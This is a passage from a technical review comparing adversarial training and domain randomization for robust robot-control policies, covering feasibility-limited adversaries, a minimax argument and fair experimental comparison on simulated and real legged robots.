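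Larger errors in setting the adversary's strength can ruin training entirely. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* with a small grid surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal, possibly in the lava. The controller loses one point for every step without reaching the goal, up to 20 steps, and 15 points for stepping into lava. The adversary always picks the lava, so the controller learns to step in immediately rather than lose 20 points on a hopeless search. Randomization fails in the same way here, because most of the possible hiding places are lava.

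Their remedy is to limit the adversary by what a controller could achieve. A setting ξ counts as feasible if the best possible controller for that setting earns at least a return of λ:

$$\mathcal F^{\lambda} = \{\,\xi : \max_{\theta} J(\theta,\xi) \ge \lambda\,\}$$

An adversary that picks an infeasible setting receives a large penalty. Users don't have to work out the right force limit in newtons, but they do have to choose λ, and the program has to train a separate controller for each setting to estimate whether it is feasible.

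Lanier and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. At every step, the simulator pushed the torso with a horizontal force drawn from a bell-like or lopsided distribution, whose two parameters the adversary chose. Some choices made the task virtually impossible. All methods used PPO. The score was the worst return over the feasible settings, measured at three values of λ per robot. Max-min training with no limit on the adversary failed consistently. Randomization over all settings did well in some cases, such as Hopper at the highest λ, but in others it left the controller vulnerable to some feasible setting. The limited adversary did best overall.

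So an adversary with the same powers either fails to train a controller or beats randomization, depending on its limit. But the randomized controller had no such limit, and it trained on impossible settings as well as feasible ones. The experiment did not include a controller randomized over the feasible settings alone, which would have separated the benefit of the limit from the benefit of the adversary.

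A middle setting also worked best for the penalty on the G1 humanoid's attacker. Random pushes can be too strong as well, and in experiments by Long and colleagues, pushes that were too strong made training collapse.

### Whether tuned randomization matches an adversary

Vinitsky and colleagues come closest to claiming that the result depends on tuning. They conclude that randomization can lead to a more robust controller if the designer chooses the ranges carefully, and that groups of adversaries do about as well without that care. In a related finding from OpenAI's Rubik's Cube work, untrained random networks transferred better than trained adversaries.

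There is also a theoretical reason to expect a match. Suppose there are finitely many controllers and simulator settings, and let σ be a random mixture of controllers and p a distribution over settings. The minimax theorem of game theory then gives

$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\xi}\; \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\sigma}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;=\; \min_{p}\,\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb E_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

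The left side is the best guaranteed return, which adversarial training aims for. The right side is the return from ordinary randomization under the least favourable distribution p. Lanier and colleagues' algorithm works this way. Its adversary supplies a distribution over force settings, and each new controller trains to maximize its average return under that distribution. On this view, the two methods differ only in how p is chosen.

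The equality has two limits in practice. Several controllers may tie for the best average under the least favourable p, and some of them can still do badly in the worst setting. The equality also covers only disturbances that the program fixes before the episode begins, so it does not apply to adversaries that react to the robot's movements.

When a test varies parameters that stay fixed during each run and scores average performance, well-chosen randomization usually matches or beats an adversary. It did so on HalfCheetah with the second friction range, and against RARL on every robot in the 2024 benchmark suite. On a real Unitree A1, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker found that their adversarial penalty could replace randomization for standing up, but randomization did better for walking. That randomization was well informed, since its ranges were the ones the team lists as plausible for the real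 robot, such as a mass of 10 to 14 kilograms and a sensor delay of up to 40 milliseconds.

The claim is weaker for worst-case performance over a grid, where M2TD3 usually beat randomization unless the range was small. On safety limits, Queeney and colleagues' adversaries did better than randomization, but the comparison used only one fairly narrow set of ranges, so the claim remains open there.

Tuning the randomization ranges seems unlikely to be enough against learned attackers. Shi and colleagues used random pushes up to the attacker's limit, and Long and colleagues gradually increased theirs, which is a form of tuning. Both robots still failed against newly trained attackers.

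### Equal effort on both sides

Vinitsky and colleagues trained every method for the same number of time steps and chose training settings with the same validation procedure. Queeney and colleagues trained every method for a million steps with the same base algorithm. But as described, none of the comparisons in this section tested the same number of settings for the randomization ranges as for the adversary's limit. Queeney and colleagues tried two adversary strengths and one set of informative ranges. Cha and colleagues compared three sets of ranges and report a single pair of limits for their own method.

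Vinitsky and colleagues report results for one, three and five adversaries but only one randomized controller. If the three adversarial variants are equally good and their measured means have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest measured mean will exceed the true mean by 0.85 standard errors on average. With ten variants, the excess would be 1.54 standard errors. Comparing the best adversarial result with the only randomized result therefore slightly favors the adversary. The bias disappears if the experimenter picks the variant on one test and reports its result on another.

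One argument for adversarial training is that it is easier to tune. Pinto and colleagues argued that nobody can list every parameter that might be wrong, and the fifth row of the safety table supports them. The adversary may also have fewer numbers to set. Three randomized parameters with five candidate widths each give 125 combinations, while a single force limit with five candidate values gives only five. This advantage shrinks if the designer widens all the ranges together, as in the humanoid and PPO comparisons, because that also leaves one number to tune. The force limit also defines the adversary's whole uncertainty set, so an error in it affects every disturbance.

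Researchers could compare the two methods fairly on one robot by training domain randomization at eight range widths and an adversary at eight force limits, with three seeds per setting, or 24 runs per method. They would select the best width and the best force limit using disturbances that neither method trained with, then train ten new seeds at each of those two settings. They would test the resulting policies on a grid of masses and frictions and against newly trained attackers. If the budget allows, they could add a third method that uses random pushes at the adversary's force limit. The two main methods together need 68 runs. Vinitsky and colleagues estimate that reproducing their whole paper, which includes at least 150 training runs, costs about 100 dollars in rented computing.
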